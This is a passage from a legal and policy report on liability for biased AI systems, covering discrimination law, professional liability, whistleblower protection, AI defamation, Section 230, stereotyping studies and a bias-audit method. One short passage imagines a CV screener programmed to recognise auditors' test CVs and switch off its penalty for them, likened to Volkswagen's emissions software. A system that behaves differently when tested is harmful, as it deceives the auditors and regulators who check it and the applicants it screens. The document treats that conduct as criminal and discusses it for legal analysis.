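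### Federal law and the word "agent"

In *Emmons v. Rose's Stores* (1997), a federal court in North Carolina counted nine federal appeals courts that had refused to hold supervisors personally liable under Title VII. The statute defines an employer as a business with at least 15 employees and "any agent" of that business, which sounds as if it includes a manager who rejects applicants. *Neal v. AccuGear* (2015), from a federal court in Indiana, gives the usual explanation for excluding managers, that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. Courts have added that Congress exempted very small businesses to spare them the cost of lawsuits, so it is unlikely to have wanted individual employees to face that cost. Shawe Rosenthal's *Individual Managers May Be Liable Under Section 1981* notes that the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination also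 reach only companies.

Judge Lin relied on the same two words when she let the claims against Workday continue, and Chang (2026) defends the common-law basis for her reading. Because Workday is a large business, her ruling does not expose its engineers to personal liability.

Individuals are more exposed under the Fair Housing Act, because its ban is not limited to landlords or companies. An estate agent who turns away Black buyers can be personally liable. The Supreme Court held in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003) that the agency's owner is not liable for the agent's discrimination merely because they own the agency. A property manager who picks a cut-off score to exclude Black tenants could be personally liable in much the same way as the estate agent.

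### Race claims under section 1981

Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, guarantees people of every race the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts. It does not limit liability to employers or cap damages. In *Smith v. Bray* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that supervisors can be personally liable if they act on a retaliatory motive and cause the employer to retaliate. Critics object that courts normally interpret section 1981 in line with Title VII, which does not make individuals liable. Shawe Rosenthal describes a Pennsylvania case, *Suero v. Motorworld*, in which the court allowed a claim against a manager who had allegedly ignored an employee's complaint.

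The women the CV screener rejected cannot use section 1981, because it does not cover sex. The statute also requires proof of intent. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that courts often apply to discrimination statutes, merely knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. If the screener penalised certain postcodes instead of career gaps, a manager who kept the penalty because a customer wanted fewer Black recruits could be liable, and so could an engineer who adjusted the weights for that purpose.

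### Helping an employer to discriminate

Many states also forbid aiding and abetting discrimination. New Jersey's ban applies to any person, "whether an employer or an employee or not". Wilentz's *Individual Employee Liability Under the Law Against Discrimination* (2018) lists what a claimant has to prove about an employee:

1. The employee aided someone whose wrongful act caused an injury.
2. The employee was aware of their role in the overall activity when they gave the help.
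3. The employee knowingly and substantially assisted the violation.

Juries have found managers liable under this rule. In *Cutri v. Tec-Cast*, a company dismissed a man during his cancer treatment. The jury found his supervisor and the chief executive individually liable for aiding and abetting, and the appeals court upheld the judgment.

Engineers are harder to hold liable because most supervise nobody. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 2.22A*, the state's standard instructions to juries, says it is unsettled whether employees without supervisory authority can be liable for aiding their employer. Ogletree's *District Court Questions Aiding and Abetting Liability for Non-Supervisory Employees Under NJLAD* reports a 2009 case in which a federal court let a claimant sue a company's president but not the president's assistant. The jury instructions add that failing to protect the claimant, or to respond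 effectively to a complaint, is not substantial assistance. An engineer who merely failed to test the screener would therefore have a good defence.

An engineer can also know about a disparity without knowing whether it is unlawful. The gap penalty is lawful under New Jersey's rules if the employer can justify it, and the vendor's engineer may not know what evidence the employer has.

Individuals face less risk of liability in California. The state's Supreme Court held in 1998 that supervisors are not personally liable for discriminatory personnel decisions, though they can be for harassment. Labor and Employment Law Insights notes that in 2024 Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's aiding-and-abetting claim under California law, which was against Workday rather than an individual.

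### Britain's rule for employees

Section 110 of the *Equality Act 2010*, the main discrimination statute in Great Britain, makes employees personally liable for discriminatory acts at work for which their employer is also responsible. The Act's official notes explain that, unlike under earlier law, the claimant need not show that the employee knew their conduct was unlawful. The employee can be liable even if the employer avoids liability by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. According to 11KBW's *Liability of authorities and individuals*, *Baldwin v Cleves School* (2024) established that a tribunal must find the individual liable if the conditions are met.

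Employees have a defence if their employer told them that the act was lawful and it was reasonable to believe this. A recruiter whose employer orders her to follow the CV screener should ask for written confirmation that doing so complies with the Equality Act. An assurance that the software is accurate would not be enough. An employer who knowingly or recklessly gives a false assurance commits an offence, punishable by a fine.

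The rule fits recruiters better than engineers, because the recruiter turns people away and the engineer only supplies the tool. But section 112 separately covers anyone who knowingly helps another person discriminate, so it could apply to an engineer at a vendor.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British trade unions, thinks section 110 is unfair to staff who have to use AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the TUC's worry that workers could be liable for the discriminatory actions of systems they cannot realistically control or predict. The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) would exempt these workers. In one of its examples, an employer tells an employee to set pay with an AI tool, and the tool's proposals are discriminatory. The employee would not be liable, but the employer would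 be unless it had a defence. The TUC argues that the employer is best placed to reduce the risk.

That is a good argument for exempting a recruiter who follows a score she cannot inspect. But the TUC's proposed wording protects any employee who relied on the system "to any extent". In another of its examples, a manager who treated the tool as one of five factors in a dismissal would escape liability, even if the manager's own prejudice had influenced the other four. The exemption would also do little for engineers, who build the system and do not rely on its decisions. The TUC's *The AI Bill project* (2024) presents the bill as the organisation's own policy, and Parliament has not passed it.

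### Why malpractice law rarely applies

Patients can sue doctors for malpractice, but Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* found that US courts had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to a professional standard. Nobody needs a licence to build hiring software. The US council that writes engineering licence exams introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

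In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what counts as reasonable care and can find a whole industry careless. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that in a malpractice case, the jury may ask only whether the professional departed from customary practice. Experts normally have to testify about what that practice is, and a professional may follow a recognised minority school of thought.

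Sharma (2025) proposes licensing engineers who build commercial AI products, holding them to mandatory standards and letting the public sue them for malpractice. One of her precedents is the 1981 collapse of walkways at a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he was not managing. The engineers' professional society rejected the argument that each engineer was responsible only for his own part, and held that whoever sealed the final design was responsible for all of it.

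Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives an AI product its final approval. This would give claimants someone to hold responsible when, as Barocas and Selbst observed, no single programmer chose to discriminate. She also thinks a licence would protect engineers from their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently, and a licensed engineer could refuse to release an untested model on similar grounds.

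Critics of licensing object that it keeps newcomers out without improving the work. Sharma quotes the finding that US cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards, which practitioners often control, lack the staff to discipline bad doctors. Sharma answers that an AI board could have lay members and proper funding, and that the FTC could use antitrust law against boards that shut out competitors.

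A harder objection is that the field has no settled standards for a board to enforce. Sharma admits that existing standards are "threadbare" compared with medical guidelines, but expects licensing to force engineers to write better ones. She also believes courts will not apply a professional standard of care without a licensing system. Choi disagrees, because courts developed malpractice law when medical and legal training were still rudimentary. He thinks the professional standard of care suits work that requires judgement, often goes wrong even when done well, and is vital to society.

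Choi doubts that AI modelling fits this description. He thinks engineers may come to agree on how to do much of it, and that society does not yet depend on it. For now he prefers strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even if it was careful. His point about dependence looks weaker in hiring, where many employers already use software to sort applicants.

For stereotyped outputs, malpractice law could protect careless engineers. If most vendors never compared the pass rates of men and women, an engineer who skipped the test would have followed customary practice. But malpractice law could also help the people harmed. Ordinary negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial losses such as a missed salary, whereas Sharma notes that courts have let some third parties recover foreseeable financial losses from professionals.

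### What the ACM and IEEE codes can do

The codes of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, and IEEE, a similar body for electrical engineers, both forbid discrimination. Under the ACM's code, members should also take extraordinary care to find the risks of machine learning systems and should report them. If the company's leaders do nothing, members may have to report the risks outside the company. IEEE's code forbids retaliation against people who report violations.

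Either body can at most expel a member, and an expelled engineer can keep working. Choi points out that professional ethics have no binding legal effect outside designated professions such as law and medicine. A code might still help an engineer who loses their job for following it. In *Pierce v. Ortho* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, which would make such a dismissal unlawful, but it ruled against the doctor who had sued. It is unclear whether a court would treat the ACM's code as an expression of public policy.

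### Who pays when an employee is sued

If a claimant sues an employee, the employer often pays. California requires employers to cover the losses staff suffer from doing their jobs or obeying instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, allows companies to cover employees who acted in good faith but does not require this for ordinary staff. Directors and senior officers often have a written promise that the company will cover them, and an engineer who signs off on models could reasonably ask for one too.

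Employment practices insurance usually covers employees as well as the company. Neither this insurance nor the employer's promise is likely to help someone who committed deliberate fraud.

### Protection for people who report bias

No US federal statute specifically protects people who report a biased model. Title VII forbids retaliation against employees who oppose an employment practice they reasonably believe violates Title VII. This could cover an engineer who complains about a hiring model, but not one who complains about a loan model, although a separate consumer finance statute protects staff at lenders. An engineer who reports that an image generator draws every nurse as a woman probably has no protection, because the pictures are not illegal.

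Employers could also cite the Justice Department's 2026 opinion to argue that nobody can now reasonably believe that a disparity alone violates Title VII. That argument should fail as long as the 1991 statute and *Griggs* stand, but it makes a complaint riskier.

California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, such as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Someone reporting a biased CV screener would do better to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of any suspected legal violation. Britain has a similarly broad law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but the act's duties on hiring software have not yet taken effect.

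General criticism of a technology is harder to protect than a report of a specific violation, because most whistleblower statutes require an accusation that the employer broke a particular law. A paper about the risks of large language models, including the stereotypes they learn, contains no such accusation. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over such a paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her.

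### What made the Volkswagen case criminal

Lying about a system can be a crime, although Title VII does not make discrimination one. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, was sentenced to seven years.

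Both men knew that the company was deceiving regulators. They would not have gone to prison just for designing an engine that polluted too much. An engineer would come close to Liang's conduct by programming the CV screener to recognise an auditor's test CVs and switch off the gap penalty for them, but not by failing to notice the penalty.

### An engineer who is told to ship

Suppose an engineer works in New Jersey for the vendor of the CV screener. Before a release, she finds that the model passes fewer women than men and traces the difference to the gap penalty. She emails the figures to her manager, who replies that the customer expects the software on Monday and tells her to ship it.

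Her email changes the vendor's position more than her own. The vendor can no longer say that it didn't know about the disparity, and applicants' lawyers may well obtain the email. The manager is now more exposed than she is, because he has authority over the release and chose to go ahead. What happens next depends on her choice:

- **She ships it and does nothing more.** An applicant could accuse her of aiding and abetting, but would have to overcome the doubt about non-supervisory staff and prove that she knew of a violation.
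- **She ships it and tells the customer that the tests found no difference.** The customer can now sue her as well as the vendor for fraud, because employees are personally liable for their own lies. The vendor also loses most of its chance of blaming the customer for using the software carelessly.
- **She refuses to ship it.** New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal. The vendor could still dismiss her and give another reason, which she might spend years disproving. If a colleague ships the model, the vendor faces the original claims and perhaps hers too.
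- **She takes the figures to the vendor's lawyers or senior executives.** This is probably the best first step for both sides. They can remove the penalty or warn the customer, and a week's delay is much cheaper than a $2 million settlement.

If the engineer worked in California, writing that the release was illegal would strengthen her claim to whistleblower protection. But if she then shipped it, she could lose her right to have the vendor cover her losses, because she would have believed the instruction was unlawful. An engineer who thinks a release is illegal is therefore safer refusing to ship it than protesting and complying.

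If the executives also tell her to ship, she can go to New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights. The state's act normally protects such a report only if the employee has first told a supervisor in writing and allowed a reasonable time to fix the problem, so she should keep proof of her email. The EEOC would be less useful, since it has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. The act does not cover disclosures to journalists, so an engineer who talked to a reporter, as Dastin's sources did about Amazon, would be protected mainly by staying anonymous.

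## Stereotyped text and images, and damage to reputation

An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman, or a chatbot that makes every burglar in its stories Black, usually doesn't break discrimination law, because no identifiable person loses a job, a loan or a home as a result. The EU's directive on equal treatment of men and women as customers expressly excludes the content of media and advertising.

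A business can face legal claims over the same stereotyped picture if it uses the picture to advertise a flat or lets staff harass a colleague with it.

### When a depiction is unlawful

The US Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, sex or certain other traits, even if the advertiser has turned nobody away. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), Black home-seekers complained that for 20 years nearly everyone pictured in the newspaper's property advertisements was white, and that the few Black people shown were usually doormen, maintenance staff or entertainers. A federal appeals court let the suit continue because the test is how an ordinary reader would understand the advertisement, whatever the advertiser intended. A developer could face the same claim if it used an image generator to depict residents of a new building and published pictures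 of 40 white families and a Black doorman.

Title VII has a similar rule for job advertisements, so an employer should check the pronouns in any advertisement for a nurse that a chatbot drafts. In Europe, the CJEU ruled in *Feryn* (2008) that a Belgian employer discriminated by saying publicly that it would not hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had come forward.

Since June 2019, a British rule has barred advertisements for any product from including gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. An advertisement may still show a woman cleaning if it does not suggest that cleaning is a woman's job. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's own regulator, first enforced the rule that August, when it banned two advertisements. One, for a Volkswagen car, showed men as astronauts and a woman sitting beside a pram. The regulator cannot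 impose fines, but it publishes its rulings, and the advertiser can no longer run the campaign.

Offensive material at work can amount to harassment under Title VII if it is severe or pervasive enough to make the workplace hostile, even if it is not aimed at a particular person. In *Sharp v. S&S Activewear* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let warehouse workers sue over violently misogynistic music that their employer allowed to play throughout the building. An employer could be liable on the same reasoning if staff kept posting generated caricatures of Black people and managers ignored complaints. A single training slide with a female nurse would fall far short of this standard.

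A chatbot's stereotypes can also lead to worse service. *Epistemic Subordination* cites research in which language models associated speakers of African American English with words such as "lazy" and "aggressive". A hotel's booking assistant might, for example, demand larger deposits from customers who write in that dialect. California's Unruh Act bans businesses from discriminating against customers and provides at least $4,000 per violation, but the customer normally has to prove intent, except in disability cases.

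A March 2026 ruling limits the act further. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Facebook had targeted them with fraudulent advertisements because of their race or national origin. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) explains that the judge rejected this part of their claim because the act covers exclusion, but these investors had received advertisements they did not want.

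A company can also face legal action for marketing its system as unbiased. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming "zero gender or racial bias" without evidence. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it used pictures of about 100,000 people. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable tests. The FTC's retreat from disparate impact in 2026 does not protect companies that make unsupported claims, because the violation is deceiving customers.

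### Defamation of a named person

A false statement about all Black men or all nurses defames no individual, because the group is too large. But if someone asks a chatbot about a named Black man and it invents a criminal record for him, that statement can defame him.

In the most advanced US case, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who complains of political bias, sued Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025. They included false claims that he had committed sexual assault and joined the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. As a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. He says he first alerted the company in December 2023.

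In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the suit. Judge Adams applied Delaware's lenient rules for the first stage of a case, and the ruling leaves open whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. Some of Starbuck's evidence is doubtful because it came from a chatbot, and a model that generates false convictions can just as easily generate false statistics about itself. He relies on the chatbot's output for the claim that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that his allegation of deliberately engineered bias also came from the chatbot. His complaints to Google are much better evidence, since a company that keeps publishing a falsehood after a warning will find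 it harder to claim that it didn't know.

OpenAI won a similar case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist did not believe it and published nothing. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its product makes mistakes.

German courts have been stricter. On 28 May 2026, a court in Munich granted a publisher an interim injunction against Google, whose AI-written search summaries had wrongly associated the publisher with subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they contained claims that were not in any of the linked pages. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the summaries themselves. Google said it would appeal.

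### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This can protect services from discrimination claims. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Craigslist was not liable under the Fair Housing Act for users' housing advertisements that included phrases such as "no minorities".

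A service loses this protection for content it helped to create or develop. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site from claims over these questions, but did protect it from claims over what users wrote in a blank comment box. The site eventually won because the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a flatmate.

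On that reasoning, a picture or sentence that a model composes should count as partly the vendor's own. According to *Reason*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, takes this view. The law professor Eugene Volokh does too, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). The judge in *Bouck* accepted this view for advertisements that Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped to write. On the same day, he dismissed a companion case in which Meta had only amplified the scammers' own advertisements. He later dismissed *Bouck* too, because federal securities law barred the claims.

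Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still describes the treatment of generative AI under Section 230 as a question of first impression. In 2024 a court protected a platform that used AI to moderate users' posts. Courts have yet to settle intermediate cases, such as a chatbot that summarises customers' racist reviews or an image generated because a user deliberately asked for a racist picture. Defendants may also have to litigate for longer before they learn whether the statute protects them. Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230* reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit called the statute a defence to liability rather than an immunity from suit.

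Free-speech protection is just as uncertain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that the company could still rely on its users' right to receive the output. The case settled. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive answer.

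Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI companies choose training data and guardrails much as editors choose articles. Critics reply that a model's words express no intention to communicate. Barthold's better argument relies on readers' right to receive ideas without the government's permission, which avoids this problem. That argument would be a strong objection to a law that banned stereotyped pictures outright, and xAI made a similar one against Colorado.

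A First Amendment defense is much weaker against the claims described above, because people are liable for the same content when they write it without AI. In 1973 the Supreme Court let Pittsburgh forbid a newspaper to list jobs under "male" and "female" headings. An employer is unlikely to gain a right to publish such advertisements by having a chatbot write them.

### Recent measurements of stereotyping

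*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) examines 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, made by four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a surgeon". Software classified each person as a man or a woman. Women make up on average about 50% of the US workforce in these occupations, but only 23.6% of the pictures showed women.

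These models often show men even in jobs that women usually do, contrary to the familiar stereotype. In the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown counted as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Women are 74% of US teachers but appeared in only 17% of one model's pictures of teachers. About half of scientists are women, but no model showed women in more than 18% of its pictures of scientists.

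The overall share of men rose from 77.0% in the oldest model to 77.3% and 81.0% in the next two, then fell to 70.1% in the newest. The third model's peak may be partly an artefact, because Gupta and Brown ran every model at a resolution of 512 pixels and that model works best at 1,024. Their classifier also had to return a label even when it found no face, and one person checked only 50 of its labels. Such errors could shift the totals by a few points but are unlikely to explain the gap for teachers.

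All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations and report that 68.5% of its pictures showed men, compared with 84.5% for the older models. This comparison deserves little weight because they made only 100 pictures with GPT-image-1, and 68.5% of 100 is not a whole number.

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. They wrote 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, such as "a person from Baltimore", and generated 100 pictures per prompt with each model. Another AI model classified the apparent race of each person, and the researchers compared the results with US census figures.

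They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Suppose the census gives a city's population as 60% Black and 40% white, and a model's pictures are 20% Black and 80% white. The two differences are 0.4 each and add up to 0.8, so the distance is 0.4, and 40 of every 100 pictures would have to change to match the census. The average distance was 0.31 for both Flux and Imagen and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion.

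All three models showed too few Black people. Imagen showed a smaller share of Black people than the census on every prompt for which the census share exceeded 5%. Stable Diffusion also showed too few white people and too many Asian people, including among chief executives. The figures for Hispanic people are unreliable because the human reviewers often disagreed with the classifier and with each other.

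Neither experiment shows what a company's pictures should look like. Mucher and colleagues point out that about 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a model that matched reality would depict about 5 in every 100 lawyers as Black. A school might want more variety than that for a careers poster, while a publisher illustrating a history of the profession might want accuracy.

### Google Photos and the Apple Card

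Most reputational damage begins with a single example that anybody can understand. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, posted on Twitter that the Google Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018 *Wired* found that the app still would not identify gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and *The New York Times* found much the same in 2023. Google had evidently decided to go without the feature rather than risk repeating the insult. Investors showed no sign of concern, and Google's shares rose 16% in one day less than three weeks later, on strong quarterly results.

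The Apple Card case shows that an accusation can do damage even if it turns out to be wrong. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, New York's financial regulator was investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

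The regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their finances can have different credit histories, which lenders may take into account. The regulator did criticise Goldman's customer service and lack of transparency. When customers asked why their limits were so low, staff could not tell them. The bank spent 16 months under suspicion partly because it could not give a convincing explanation when the complaint first appeared.

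### Gemini and the price of Alphabet's shares

Google's attempt to avoid stereotypes also caused a scandal. In February 2024 users found that its Gemini chatbot drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian, and America's founding fathers as Black. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the next day that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable". The feature returned in August, at first only for paying customers.

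On Monday 26 February, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 4.4%, and news reports blamed Gemini for the loss of tens of billions of dollars in market value. The usual way to test such a claim is an event study, which subtracts the return investors would have expected given the market's movement from the actual return. The Nasdaq index fell by about 0.1% that day. If Alphabet's shares normally move in line with the index, 4.3 percentage points of the fall remain unexplained, or about $77 billion for a company then worth about $1.8 trillion.

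That is an unusually large fall for Alphabet, but it came two trading days after the story broke. When Google withdrew the feature on the Thursday, Alphabet's shares rose by about 1%. The result depends heavily on the dates chosen. Counting from that Thursday raises the unexplained loss to around 6%, mainly because excellent results from the chipmaker Nvidia had just lifted the whole index.

Investors were also worried that Google was falling behind in AI, and the pictures may have mattered to them mainly as a sign of poor engineering. The $77 billion is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the incident's effect that day. By 18 March, after reports that Apple might use Gemini in the iPhone, the shares were above their price before the fall, so the incident probably did no lasting damage to the share price.

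### Grok and the order on "woke AI"

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Shortly before, xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts and apologised, blaming a change to its code that had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users. Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Yet on 14 July the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for three competitors. xAI had no publicly traded shares, so its loss cannot be estimated from a share price.

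Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings, obviously referring to Gemini. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual and historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a partisan ideology. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

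A vendor with a scandal like Gemini's could therefore now lose a government contract as well as its reputation. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and to let staff report outputs that break the principles. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to disclose how they build, train and modify their models. The memo also exempts some purchases, including those for the Defense Department's national security systems.

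The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed its own clause in March 2026. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked it to delete the "unbiased AI" requirements, which they called ill-defined. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also objected to parts of a revised draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued the final clause on 1 October, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives its effective date as 19 October. The Pentagon issued guidance for its own buyers the same month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

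The complaint that the order is vague is fair. A vendor's chatbot that secretly adds the word "diverse" to every request for a picture of a person is hard to defend under the order, particularly if the user wanted a medieval pope. But if a model draws 97% of programmers as men, when 78% of American programmers are men, correcting it makes the pictures more accurate, and an official could still call the correction ideological. The vendor's safest course is to tell the agency about the adjustment, let users switch it off and keep the workforce figures that justify it. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

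## How to run a bias audit

A bias audit tests whether a system's outputs differ between protected groups. If the system selects people, the auditor mainly compares how often members of each group pass. The arithmetic is easy, and most bad audits go wrong before it, when the auditor decides whom to count and works out who belongs to which group.

The steps below use hiring software as the example but also apply to software used for loans and tenancies. They work less well for software that generates text or pictures. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that comparing selection rates requires a yes-or-no decision, so it can miss bias in software that writes summaries of candidates.

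### Define the decision

Hiring often has several stages. Software might screen the CVs, applicants might then take a test, and a recruiter might interview whoever is left. The auditor should record which stage the audit covers, along with the software version, the pass mark, the jobs and the dates.

The auditor also has to decide who counts as an applicant. Under the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, an applicant is anyone who has shown an interest in being considered, except people who later withdraw.

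An employer needs separate figures for its screening software, even if its hires look balanced. The guidelines normally let an employer check the final results of hiring first and examine the separate stages only if those results differ between groups, but relying on this is risky. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state's written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence to a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test.

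### Choose the groups and find out who is in them

US employers usually start with sex and the racial and ethnic categories on the EEO-1, a form larger companies use to report the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC. They should also compare applicants aged 40 and over with younger ones, because the federal age discrimination statute protects people from age 40. Disability is harder to audit, since few applicants disclose it and disabilities differ so much. Asking disabled people to try the software will often reveal more than comparing pass rates.

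The best source of data is a voluntary form that applicants fill in when they apply. The employer should store the answers where neither the model nor the recruiters can access them.

Federal pressure to keep such data is weakening. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the EEO-1, which companies with at least 100 employees have had to file since 1966. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the proposal would also end the related record-keeping duties. The form covers employees, so an employer could still ask applicants the same questions.

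If applicants did not give their race, an auditor can estimate it. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the applicant's surname and address:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 10 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black are therefore 5 to 1, or 83%. The auditor should count the applicant as 0.83 of a Black applicant and 0.17 of a white one, because assigning everyone to their most likely group hides the uncertainty.

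Estimating race for an audit is probably lawful in the United States. Mucher and colleagues argue that the constitutional objection to classifying people by race applies to giving out benefits or burdens, and that courts have not treated classification for an investigation the same way. In Europe, data protection law gives special protection to data on race and health, but not to data on sex or age, so the employer in Madrid would need a specific legal ground to collect or infer an applicant's race. The AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias, with strict safeguards.

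### Calculate the rates

Two formulas are enough for a system that passes or rejects people:

- selection rate = number of people in the group who pass ÷ number in the group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 180 of 800 women (22.5%) pass. The women's impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75.

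Many systems give a score and leave the pass mark to the employer. For these, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) uses the share of each group that scores above the median, the score that divides all the applicants into two equal halves:

- scoring rate = number in the group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ number in the group
- impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

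DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". 54.3% of the 92 men and 44.7% of the 76 women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

### Test whether chance could explain the difference

Even a fair process will pass slightly more men in one month and slightly more women in the next. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed difference with the differences that chance would normally produce:

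z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example with 1,000 men and 800 women, p is 480 ÷ 1,800, or 26.7%. The square root is 0.021, so z is 0.075 ÷ 0.021, or about 3.6.

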